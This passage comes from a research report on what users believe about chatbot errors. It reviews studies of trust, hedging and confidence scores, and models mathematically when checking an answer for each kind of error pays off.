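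Lin calls these informal accounts folk theories and cites user studies in which people confused generating an answer with searching for one. The theory that a model looks up its answers is partly true, because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, but Lin points out that most output recombines patterns from many sources. Knowing that a model was trained on a great deal of text does not by itself correct the mistake. In the Searchlight poll, 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 28% knew what the systems do with a question. Some people seem to think that the system stores the text and looks answers up in it.

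### How people generalise from one answer

Most users see a chatbot get some things right and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, ranging from law and medicine to arithmetic and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the link between the answer people see and what they then expect.

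For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom has little bearing on arithmetic. To find the exceptions, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimate. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People therefore seem to react more strongly to errors, as the perfect automation schema suggests, but they usually don't change their estimate after a single error.

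Vafa and colleagues use this framework to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. The share of right answers a user gets from model f is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model raises t, but it can also change h by encouraging people to ask harder questions. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who has learned A's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user assumes that B can do all of mathematics, asks it 100 questions of each kind and gets 200 right answers out of 300. B is the better model, but a third of its answers are wrong.

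To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared what people would expect of eight models with what the models got right. The score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a right answer gains, relying on the model pays only when b is greater than α(1 − b), or b > α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The table shows the scores for four of the eight models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

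| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for errors was low and worst when it was highest, but the reversal was small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and GPT-4 only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates for 500 pairs of questions, not the beliefs of people who had used each model. The result therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4 misled people much more than weaker models did, but it suggests that people were poor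 at anticipating where any of the models would fail.

The result is useful mainly as history, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and current models get far more of these test questions right. Vafa and colleagues also expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about language models. The result concerns error regions, because respondents judged whether an answer would be right, not what form a mistake would take.

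Some of the failures would surprise people who expect an AI model to work like a calculator. Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a player held after a series of swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical problem. Anyone who expected a program to apply the same procedure each time would have wrongly expected it to solve both. Llama-2 also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. Someone who thought of it as a knowledgeable economist would have wrongly expected it to get the arithmetic right, and so would someone who thought of it as a calculator.

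### Treating a chatbot as a human expert

Some evidence suggests that people think of chatbots more as people than as calculators. In March 2025, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 65% of American users had had spoken conversations with a language model, and 34% did so regularly. Lin cites nationally representative studies in which the public came to see AI as more human-like over time, and user studies in which human-like features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk.

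Schneider and colleagues looked for a similar change within single conversations, analysing about 295,000 that people had in English with a range of models between April and August 2023. From their second message onwards, users wrote more as they would to a person by some measures, such as saying thank you more often. Schneider and colleagues suggest that users first think of a machine and switch to thinking of a person once they read a fluent reply. That is possible, but users have no reason to thank a chatbot before it replies, and the thanks typically came in the last message. Politeness is also weak evidence of which mistakes a user expects.

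Users who think of a chatbot as a human expert would correctly expect some of its errors, since experts and language models are both less reliable on obscure subjects. But honest experts usually know when they have forgotten a source, and they don't make one up. Users who expect the same of a chatbot have no more reason to check that a reference exists than users who think of it as a database. The case for telling users that chatbots fabricate references therefore doesn't depend on everyone thinking of a chatbot as a calculator.

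### Low trust and selective checking

Most people don't report high trust in AI, which suggests that they don't expect near-perfect answers from it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, only 6% of American adults who had seen such summaries trusted them a lot in August 2025, while 46% had little or no trust in them. Healthcare Dive reports a Pew finding from April 2026 that only 18% rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* puts the figure at 65% for information from doctors and other healthcare providers.

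Some of the people who trust AI least do not use it. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of American adults never used chatbots in February 2026. Of these, 76% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason, and 45% called it a major one. A notice inside a chatbot will not reach them. A notice may matter more for the six in ten adults who read AI summaries in search results (*Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), since people can come across these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot.

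People use chatbots for important questions despite low trust in them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, of whom 34% had used a chatbot for at least one health purpose and 25% had used one to diagnose symptoms. Of the health users, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. Convenience explains part of this. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* reports that people who get health information from social media and AI chatbots are more likely to call these sources convenient than accurate.

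These figures count against the perfect automation schema as a description of how Americans see chatbots. They count less against the lookup belief, because someone can believe that a chatbot looks things up and still think it relies on unreliable websites. A reference to a respected journal would reassure that person. Their low trust would lead them to check whether the source is reputable, when it may not exist at all.

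*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey asked mostly open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Of the participants who used such tools, 82% already knew that language models can hallucinate and 68% had noticed it themselves. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large loss.

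The schema's prediction that one error breaks trust fits at most the last group. Even in that group, some people described a gradual decline, and others lost trust only when they saw an example in the survey. One wrote that the example "makes me feel insecure" about every answer AI had ever given. Some of the 49% may have had little to react to, because nearly a third of participants had not knowingly seen a hallucination in their own use.

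About half of participants (51%) said they checked answers only in some situations, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. They were more likely to check for university or professional work, when a mistake would be serious or when an answer seemed strange. Checking when a mistake would be serious is sensible, but waiting for an answer to seem strange works less well for errors that look normal, such as a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but they could not report the ones they had missed.

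The survey probably overstates how careful users are. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so the sample is likely to be better informed than the public. Some participants said both that they checked everything and that they accepted summaries without question. The paper also cites a business survey in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. The belief that ChatGPT looks up its answers also appears among the reasons for not checking. One participant trusted that it had taken its information "from valid Google sources".

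When asked what would help, 20% of participants wanted ChatGPT to cite its sources consistently and 16% wanted clear warnings about uncertainty. Several asked for a confidence score. The paper does not mention anyone asking for a list of error types, but this is weak evidence that participants would not find one useful, because people tend to suggest features they have seen elsewhere.

### How far the premise holds

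Few Americans hold the strong version of the calculator picture, in which chatbots are almost always right. Close to half, including regular users, hold a weaker version, in which a chatbot retrieves its answers. That estimate comes from one multiple-choice question in one country. In the same poll, college graduates did better than other respondents on questions about how AI learns and what hallucination means, while older people were more likely to think that programmers had written rules for the AI's writing. The German-speaking participants knew much more about hallucination, but they were far from typical users.

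A notice about fabrication would therefore tell roughly half of American adults something they do not know. It should say in plain words that a chatbot may cite works that do not exist, because many people misunderstand the term "hallucinate". In the Searchlight poll, 21% thought a hallucinating AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users who know the term could still learn which details to check. Warnings about outdated facts probably add less for people who think of a chatbot as a database, since they already have a reason to expect such errors.

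## Theory: when the kind of error is worth more than its probability

A user who learns that a chatbot can invent citations still has to decide whether to look each one up. Most citations will be genuine, and every search takes time. A simple decision model shows when checking is worthwhile and what a confidence score and a list of error types each contribute to that decision.

### When a check pays

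Suppose that answer i is wrong with probability p_i, and that a share s_k of the model's errors are of type k. A check for that type costs c_k and catches the error with probability d_k. If the user misses the error, the loss is L_k. Checking pays when

p_i × s_k × d_k × L_k > c_k

The left-hand side is the loss the user can expect to avoid. Say an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, 70% of errors are invented citations, a search always exposes them, and a missed one takes 40 minutes to fix. A search then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 × 40 = 5.6 minutes of fixing, so a user who can do it in one minute should.

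Factories have long used a simpler version. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule that a manufacturer keeps costs lowest by inspecting either every incoming part or none. Inspecting every part is cheaper if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chains of AI agents. Its checks catch only errors carried over from an earlier step, so even a perfect check has limited value when most errors arise in the agent's own work. Similarly, looking up every citation has limited value for a user if most of the errors are in the figures.

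A confidence score estimates p_i, which helps the user choose which answers to check. The shares s_k in an error profile help them choose what to check in those answers. A good notice can also raise d_k by explaining how to check, since a user who only follows the link can miss an invented reference. The user usually knows L_k best, and a quarter of the participants surveyed by Ryser and colleagues said they took it into account.

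Dividing the expected saving by the checking time gives the expected saving per minute of checking, p_i × (s_k d_k L_k / c_k). The bracketed part depends only on the error type, and p_i depends only on the answer. As a rule of thumb, knowing the error types is more useful than knowing p_i when the bracketed part varies more between types than p_i varies between answers.

The model assumes that each answer contains at most one error and that the mix of error types is the same at every level of confidence.

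### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user has 100 answers about the law, each with one citation, one figure and one legal rule, and 20 of the answers are wrong. A confidence score flags 40 answers as doubtful, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Every check is perfect, and any missed error loses the user 40 minutes.

| Error type | Errors | Time per check | Minutes per error found, all answers | Flagged answers only | Other answers only |
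|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 14 | 1 minute | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| Outdated figure | 4 | 2 minutes | 50 | 25 | 150 |
| Misstated legal rule | 2 | 10 minutes | 500 | 250 | 1,500 |

A check is worthwhile wherever the number in the last three columns is below 40, the loss from a missed error. The user should therefore check the citation in every answer, check the figure only in flagged answers, and not check the legal rule. The next table compares this plan with some others.

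| What the user checks | Time | Errors found | Minutes saved, after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in every answer | 1,300 minutes | 20 | −500 |
| Everything in flagged answers | 520 minutes | 16 | 120 |
| Citations in every answer | 100 minutes | 14 | 460 |
| Citations in every answer, figures in flagged ones | 180 minutes | about 17 | 508 |

In this example, knowing the kind of error is more useful than knowing its probability, because the time needed to find an error differs seventyfold between types but only sixfold between flagged and unflagged answers. The confidence score is most useful for deciding which answers should get the slower checks. If a misstated rule wasted ten hours of a lawyer's time, checking the rule would save time overall in the flagged answers but not in the others.

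The comparison slightly understates how useful the score is, because it assumes that a user with only a score makes all three checks. A sensible user might start with the quickest. Checking only the citations in the flagged answers takes 40 minutes and finds about 11 errors. But an error profile would help even if the score were perfect. If the score flagged exactly the 20 wrong answers, a user who checked the citation first, then the figure, then the rule, and stopped at the first error in each answer would need 52 minutes to find all 20. A user who worked in the opposite order, perhaps because the legal rule seemed most important, would need 250 minutes.

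The result also depends on the assumption that the mix of errors is the same at every confidence level. If the four errors in unflagged answers were all invented citations, the combined plan would find 18 errors. If none were, the user would waste an hour looking up citations in those answers. In the test on Saudi and European data protection law described earlier, invented citations had nearly the same stated confidence as correct answers, which points towards the first possibility.

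### When a new model makes different errors

Now suppose the developer replaces the model. The new one also gets 20 answers wrong, but it misstates the legal rule in 14 of them and invents a citation in only 2. A user who follows the old notice spends 100 minutes looking up citations and finds 2 errors, so the checking takes more time than it saves.

With the new model, finding one error takes 50 minutes of checking citations, 50 of checking figures or 71 of checking legal rules. These times are so close that the error type hardly matters, but errors are still six times as common in flagged answers as in the rest. The best plan is to check everything in the flagged answers, which takes 520 minutes and finds 16 errors. A user with only the score could have followed this plan without knowing that the model had changed.

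The two messages can still be worth more together than apart. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the most a person could reduce their expected loss by using it. Two pieces of information are complements if their joint value is greater than the sum of their separate values. In the example, suppose the user knows both error profiles but thinks it equally likely that the product runs on the old model or the new one. With an up-to-date notice, the user would know which.

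| What the user has | Best plan | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | Citations in every answer | 220 |
| Score only | Citations in every answer, figures in flagged ones | 268 |
| Notice only | Old model: citations in every answer. New model: no checks | 230 |
| Both | Old model: citations in every answer, figures in flagged ones. New model: everything in flagged answers | 314 |

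The score alone adds 48 minutes and the notice alone adds 10, but together they add 94. Most of the difference comes from the legal rule, which is worth checking only if the user knows both that the model often misstates rules and that this answer is doubtful. The two messages are not always complements. If a missed error wastes 30 minutes instead of 40, checking the rule is never worthwhile, and the two messages together add 40 minutes, less than the 48 minutes their separate gains add up to.

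The notice is worth only 10 minutes by itself because this user would have looked up the citations anyway. For this reason, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of new information against the decisions people already make. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its citations from a database might check none of them, and the notice about the old model would be worth 460 minutes to that person.

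Extra information cannot harm a person who uses it perfectly, but Amin and colleagues show that it can harm someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent. A confidence score of 60% may already reflect the risk that the citation is invented. A user who then trusts the answer less because of the notice counts that risk twice and may reject too many good answers.

### Errors that people can predict

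So far we have assumed that the user knows the error profile exactly. In practice, people have to learn and remember where a system fails, and some patterns are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers sorted objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting advice earns money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

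Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that players had to discover, such as being wrong about every small circle. Bansal and colleagues call the line between a system's successes and its failures the error boundary. One player learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later worked out that the colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when one combination of features described the errors, such as red squares, than when two did, such as red squares and small circles. They did worse when the objects had more features. Players improved with practice if Marvin was always right outside the error region, even when it was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects inside. But when it was wrong about 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50%. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore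 be very different to work with.

The researchers had 25 workers per condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes the game look easier to learn than it was. The players also learned about error regions by trial and error, whereas a notice would describe them. Language models resemble the harder version of the game, since GPT-4o invented some references even on depression, a well-studied subject. This is a reason to tell users about errors instead of leaving them to find the pattern. A notice about error types is also easier to use, because users only have to look citations up, not predict which ones are invented.

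Knowing the pattern of errors can also help people prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a game-playing AI that researchers made fail in particular situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere. A user who knows that a chatbot gives outdated rules can also paste in the current text of the law before asking. The decision model leaves out this benefit because it counts only errors that users catch afterwards.

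What people have learned about a system's errors can hurt them when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the same game. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed old errors. If it also introduced errors in new places, they did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn where it made errors.

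Real classifiers can change just as much. When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but it was right in only 40% of the cases the old version had got right. Between the BBC's two audits, the mix of errors in AI assistants changed within six months. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) suggests rewriting the descriptions of a model's behavior whenever the developer updates the model, which could spare users some of the relearning.

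### Limited memory and habituation

A complete error profile might be too long to remember. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of a system's failures be simple, give users something they can act on, and cover only failures that are common or serious. They cite earlier findings that too much detail makes people worse at spotting errors and that people start to ignore messages they see constantly.

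Ignoring advice can also be rational, as Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), a paper about computer security. Everyone who follows the advice has to put time into it, but it helps only those who would otherwise have been harmed. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice against it saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than one second a day. Herley also describes users as having a limited amount of effort to give, so once they reach that limit, they can follow new advice only by dropping old advice. At the time, one US government agency offered 51 security tips, each at least a page long.

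Advice to check citations could also stop being worthwhile as models improve. At the 0.2% rate of the best models in the Thai law test mentioned earlier, a user who needs a minute per check would spend more than eight hours for each invented section found. That may be worthwhile for a court filing, but for everyday questions most people would give up after hundreds of searches that found nothing. A notice should therefore stop listing an error type once it becomes rare, unless the consequences are severe.

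Some checks don't need a person. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), rule-based tools can check a reference for a fraction of a cent. A product could run such a tool itself and limit its notice to errors that only users can catch. Users may give up on the product if it leaves them too much to check. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), which draws on interviews with users, points out that a language model saves time only if prompting it and verifying and repairing its output take less effort than the old way of working.

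### False safety

Users who read that a chatbot may invent citations might conclude that its figures are safe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found a similar problem with warnings on false news headlines. If a headline has no warning, fact-checkers may have verified it or never checked it, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers check a random half without error. A headline without a warning is then true with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%. Readers can reasonably trust such headlines more, but they will also trust the false ones among them more.

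In one experiment with 1,568 participants, the researchers stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines shown to one group. Participants in that group were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. Overall, the warnings still reduced sharing of false headlines from about 30% to 21%. In an earlier experiment with a less noticeable warning, the decrease for marked headlines and the increase for unmarked ones were both much smaller.

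Unlike these warnings, a notice about error types doesn't mark any particular answer as false. It is closer to a label on AI-generated images, which identifies a kind of content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which such labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. If notices about error types have a similar effect, warning users about invented citations could make them less careful about everything else.

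How much this matters depends on which errors the notice leaves out. In the worked example with the old model, missing all 14 invented citations loses the user 560 minutes. If missing a misstated legal rule loses them 400 minutes instead of 40, missing two loses 800. A notice would then do more harm than good if it led a user to catch every invented citation but miss two misstated rules they would otherwise have caught. But extra trust is useful where the system is reliable. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on a classifier when there was no warning, and in those cases it was usually right.

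When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, because participants could see that a headline with no stamp had not been checked. Explaining the system was not enough, since the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps had also read that unchecked headlines would have no label. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a notice that also names the error types the developer has tested for and found to be rare, and those it has not tested for.

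## Experiments that show people the system's confidence

Experiments show that people respond to confidence scores. Whether they make better decisions depends on how good the score is and on what they can do when it is low.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After each prediction, they could keep their own answer or switch to a model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

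When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they switched to its prediction much more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they switched about equally often whether it was confident or not. Their trust was better calibrated with the scores, but their final predictions were no more accurate. When the model was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so they rarely had reason to switch. When it was unsure, the cases were also hard for participants, whose own predictions were still worse than the model's. Overall, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.

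A confidence score also can't show which of the answers with that score are wrong. Suppose ten predictions all have a calibrated score of 60%. Six are right, and a user who rejects all ten gets only four right. Rejecting some of them helps only if the user can recognise the wrong ones, which requires knowledge that the score doesn't reflect. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants such knowledge by withholding marital status from the model. This lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the extra knowledge did not noticeably help the participants.

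The format of a confidence score also matters. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) had 50 people judge whether 15 photographs showed skin cancer, with advice from a model that was correct on 12 of them. Confidence shown as a percentage, even a calibrated one, had no detectable effect on when people switched to the model's answer. When people saw confidence as a frequency, they switched more often at higher confidence. For example, they might read that the model would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and be correct on 51 of those.

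No format stopped people from switching to wrong advice. They did so in 44% of cases without a score and in 50% to 61% with one, though each figure comes from only 18 to 24 decisions. In one case, 86% of participants had correctly identified a cancer that the model called benign with 94% confidence (before calibration). A score does not protect people from an error like this and may persuade them to give up a right answer.

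### When the score is misleading

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether it is right, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles the label was "calibrated", meaning high for right advice or low for wrong advice. In seven it was the reverse, and in five it was medium.

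Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated confidence labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people made the harmful choice with how often they made the helpful one, using an index where 1 means equally often. When people started with a right answer and got wrong advice, the index for abandoning their answer was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. When they started with a wrong answer and got right advice, the index for rejecting the advice was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones.

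These results show mainly that people follow confident advice. When the advice is wrong, "miscalibrated" means that its label was high. Participants followed the labels even though only 8 of the 15 puzzles had a high label on right advice or a low label on wrong advice. The calibrated labels were better than ordinary calibration requires, because they separated right from wrong advice perfectly. Nobody solved the puzzles with unlabelled advice, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than none. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

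Participants rated the usefulness of advice labelled as high-confidence at 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 for advice labelled as low-confidence. Ratings depended much less on whether the label matched the correctness of the advice (2.21 against 2.09). A company that relied on such ratings would have a reason to overstate its system's confidence.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it helps to tell users that an AI's confidence scores are off. They ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People without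 its help were right about 65% of the time.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem. In the second experiment, participants learned at the start which kind of AI they had, and after each practice photograph they learned whether it had been right. Those with the overconfident AI read, for instance, that it could claim 90% confidence and be right only 70% of the time. About three-quarters of participants recognised the problem, but their decisions were hardly any better.

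| AI's average confidence | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, not disclosed | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80%, disclosed | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60%, not disclosed | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60%, disclosed | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, not disclosed | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70%, disclosed | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |

The rates are useful mainly for comparing groups. Disclosing overconfidence reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, so accuracy hardly changed. Participants seem to have become more cautious without getting better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were as accurate as before. Trust fell even when participants were told that the AI was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested.

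The wording may have contributed to this, because the example described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. A participant who took 20 points off a score of 80% would get 60%, which is below people's own accuracy, and would sensibly reject the advice. This can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, because participants who reasoned the same way would accept more of its advice. The design also combined disclosure with feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

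Like a notice about error types, this disclosure was a fixed statement about the system, but it did not name any type of error or give participants anything to look up. Its failure suggests that notices that only describe a system as unreliable will do little, but it is much weaker evidence against notices that tell users what to check.

### What language models know and what users think they know

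The probabilities a language model computes for its possible answers can indicate how likely it is to be right, but users normally see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this confidence the text conveys to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

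The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence and 0.59 to 0.60 for readers' confidence. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. Readers also generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The models were right on 50% to 63% of these questions, because the researchers had chosen them from across the range of internal confidence. Readers may overestimate accuracy less on easier questions.

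In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of varying length that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the phrases closely but also rose with length. Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation (AUC 0.54) than after a single sentence with no explanation (0.57). A long explanation can therefore undo some of the effect of an honest expression of doubt.

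The researchers had varied the phrases independently of the models' confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to fit the internal confidence. For these responses, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so, like the participants in the income study, they had no better answer of their own.

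### "I'm not sure, but"

A system can express its confidence in words instead of a score. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, although it means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

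In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges with 404 participants, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

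| Group | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | 72.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The d′ values are rough because they come from estimated averages in an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that people who saw first-person hedges became better at spotting wrong answers, not just more cautious. People in the "No AI" row never saw the AI's answers, so their figures measure how often they reached the same answer as the AI on their own.

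Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have helped by pointing to the errors. In the first-person group, d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. People in this group agreed with 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges at all. Occasional hedges seem to have acted as a general reminder that the system could be wrong. People also reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers should do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

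People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. The people without AI gave the most correct answers and took less time than those who saw unhedged answers. This is partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than most products are.

### Is current models' stated confidence any good?

The value of a score depends on the model behind it, and recent models differ widely. To compare 15 of them, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and asked each model for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers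 used the Brier score:

B = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about as well as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time.

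The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can score well even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports progress on a different task, judging whether a text is faithful to its source. The judgements of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier models from the same companies.

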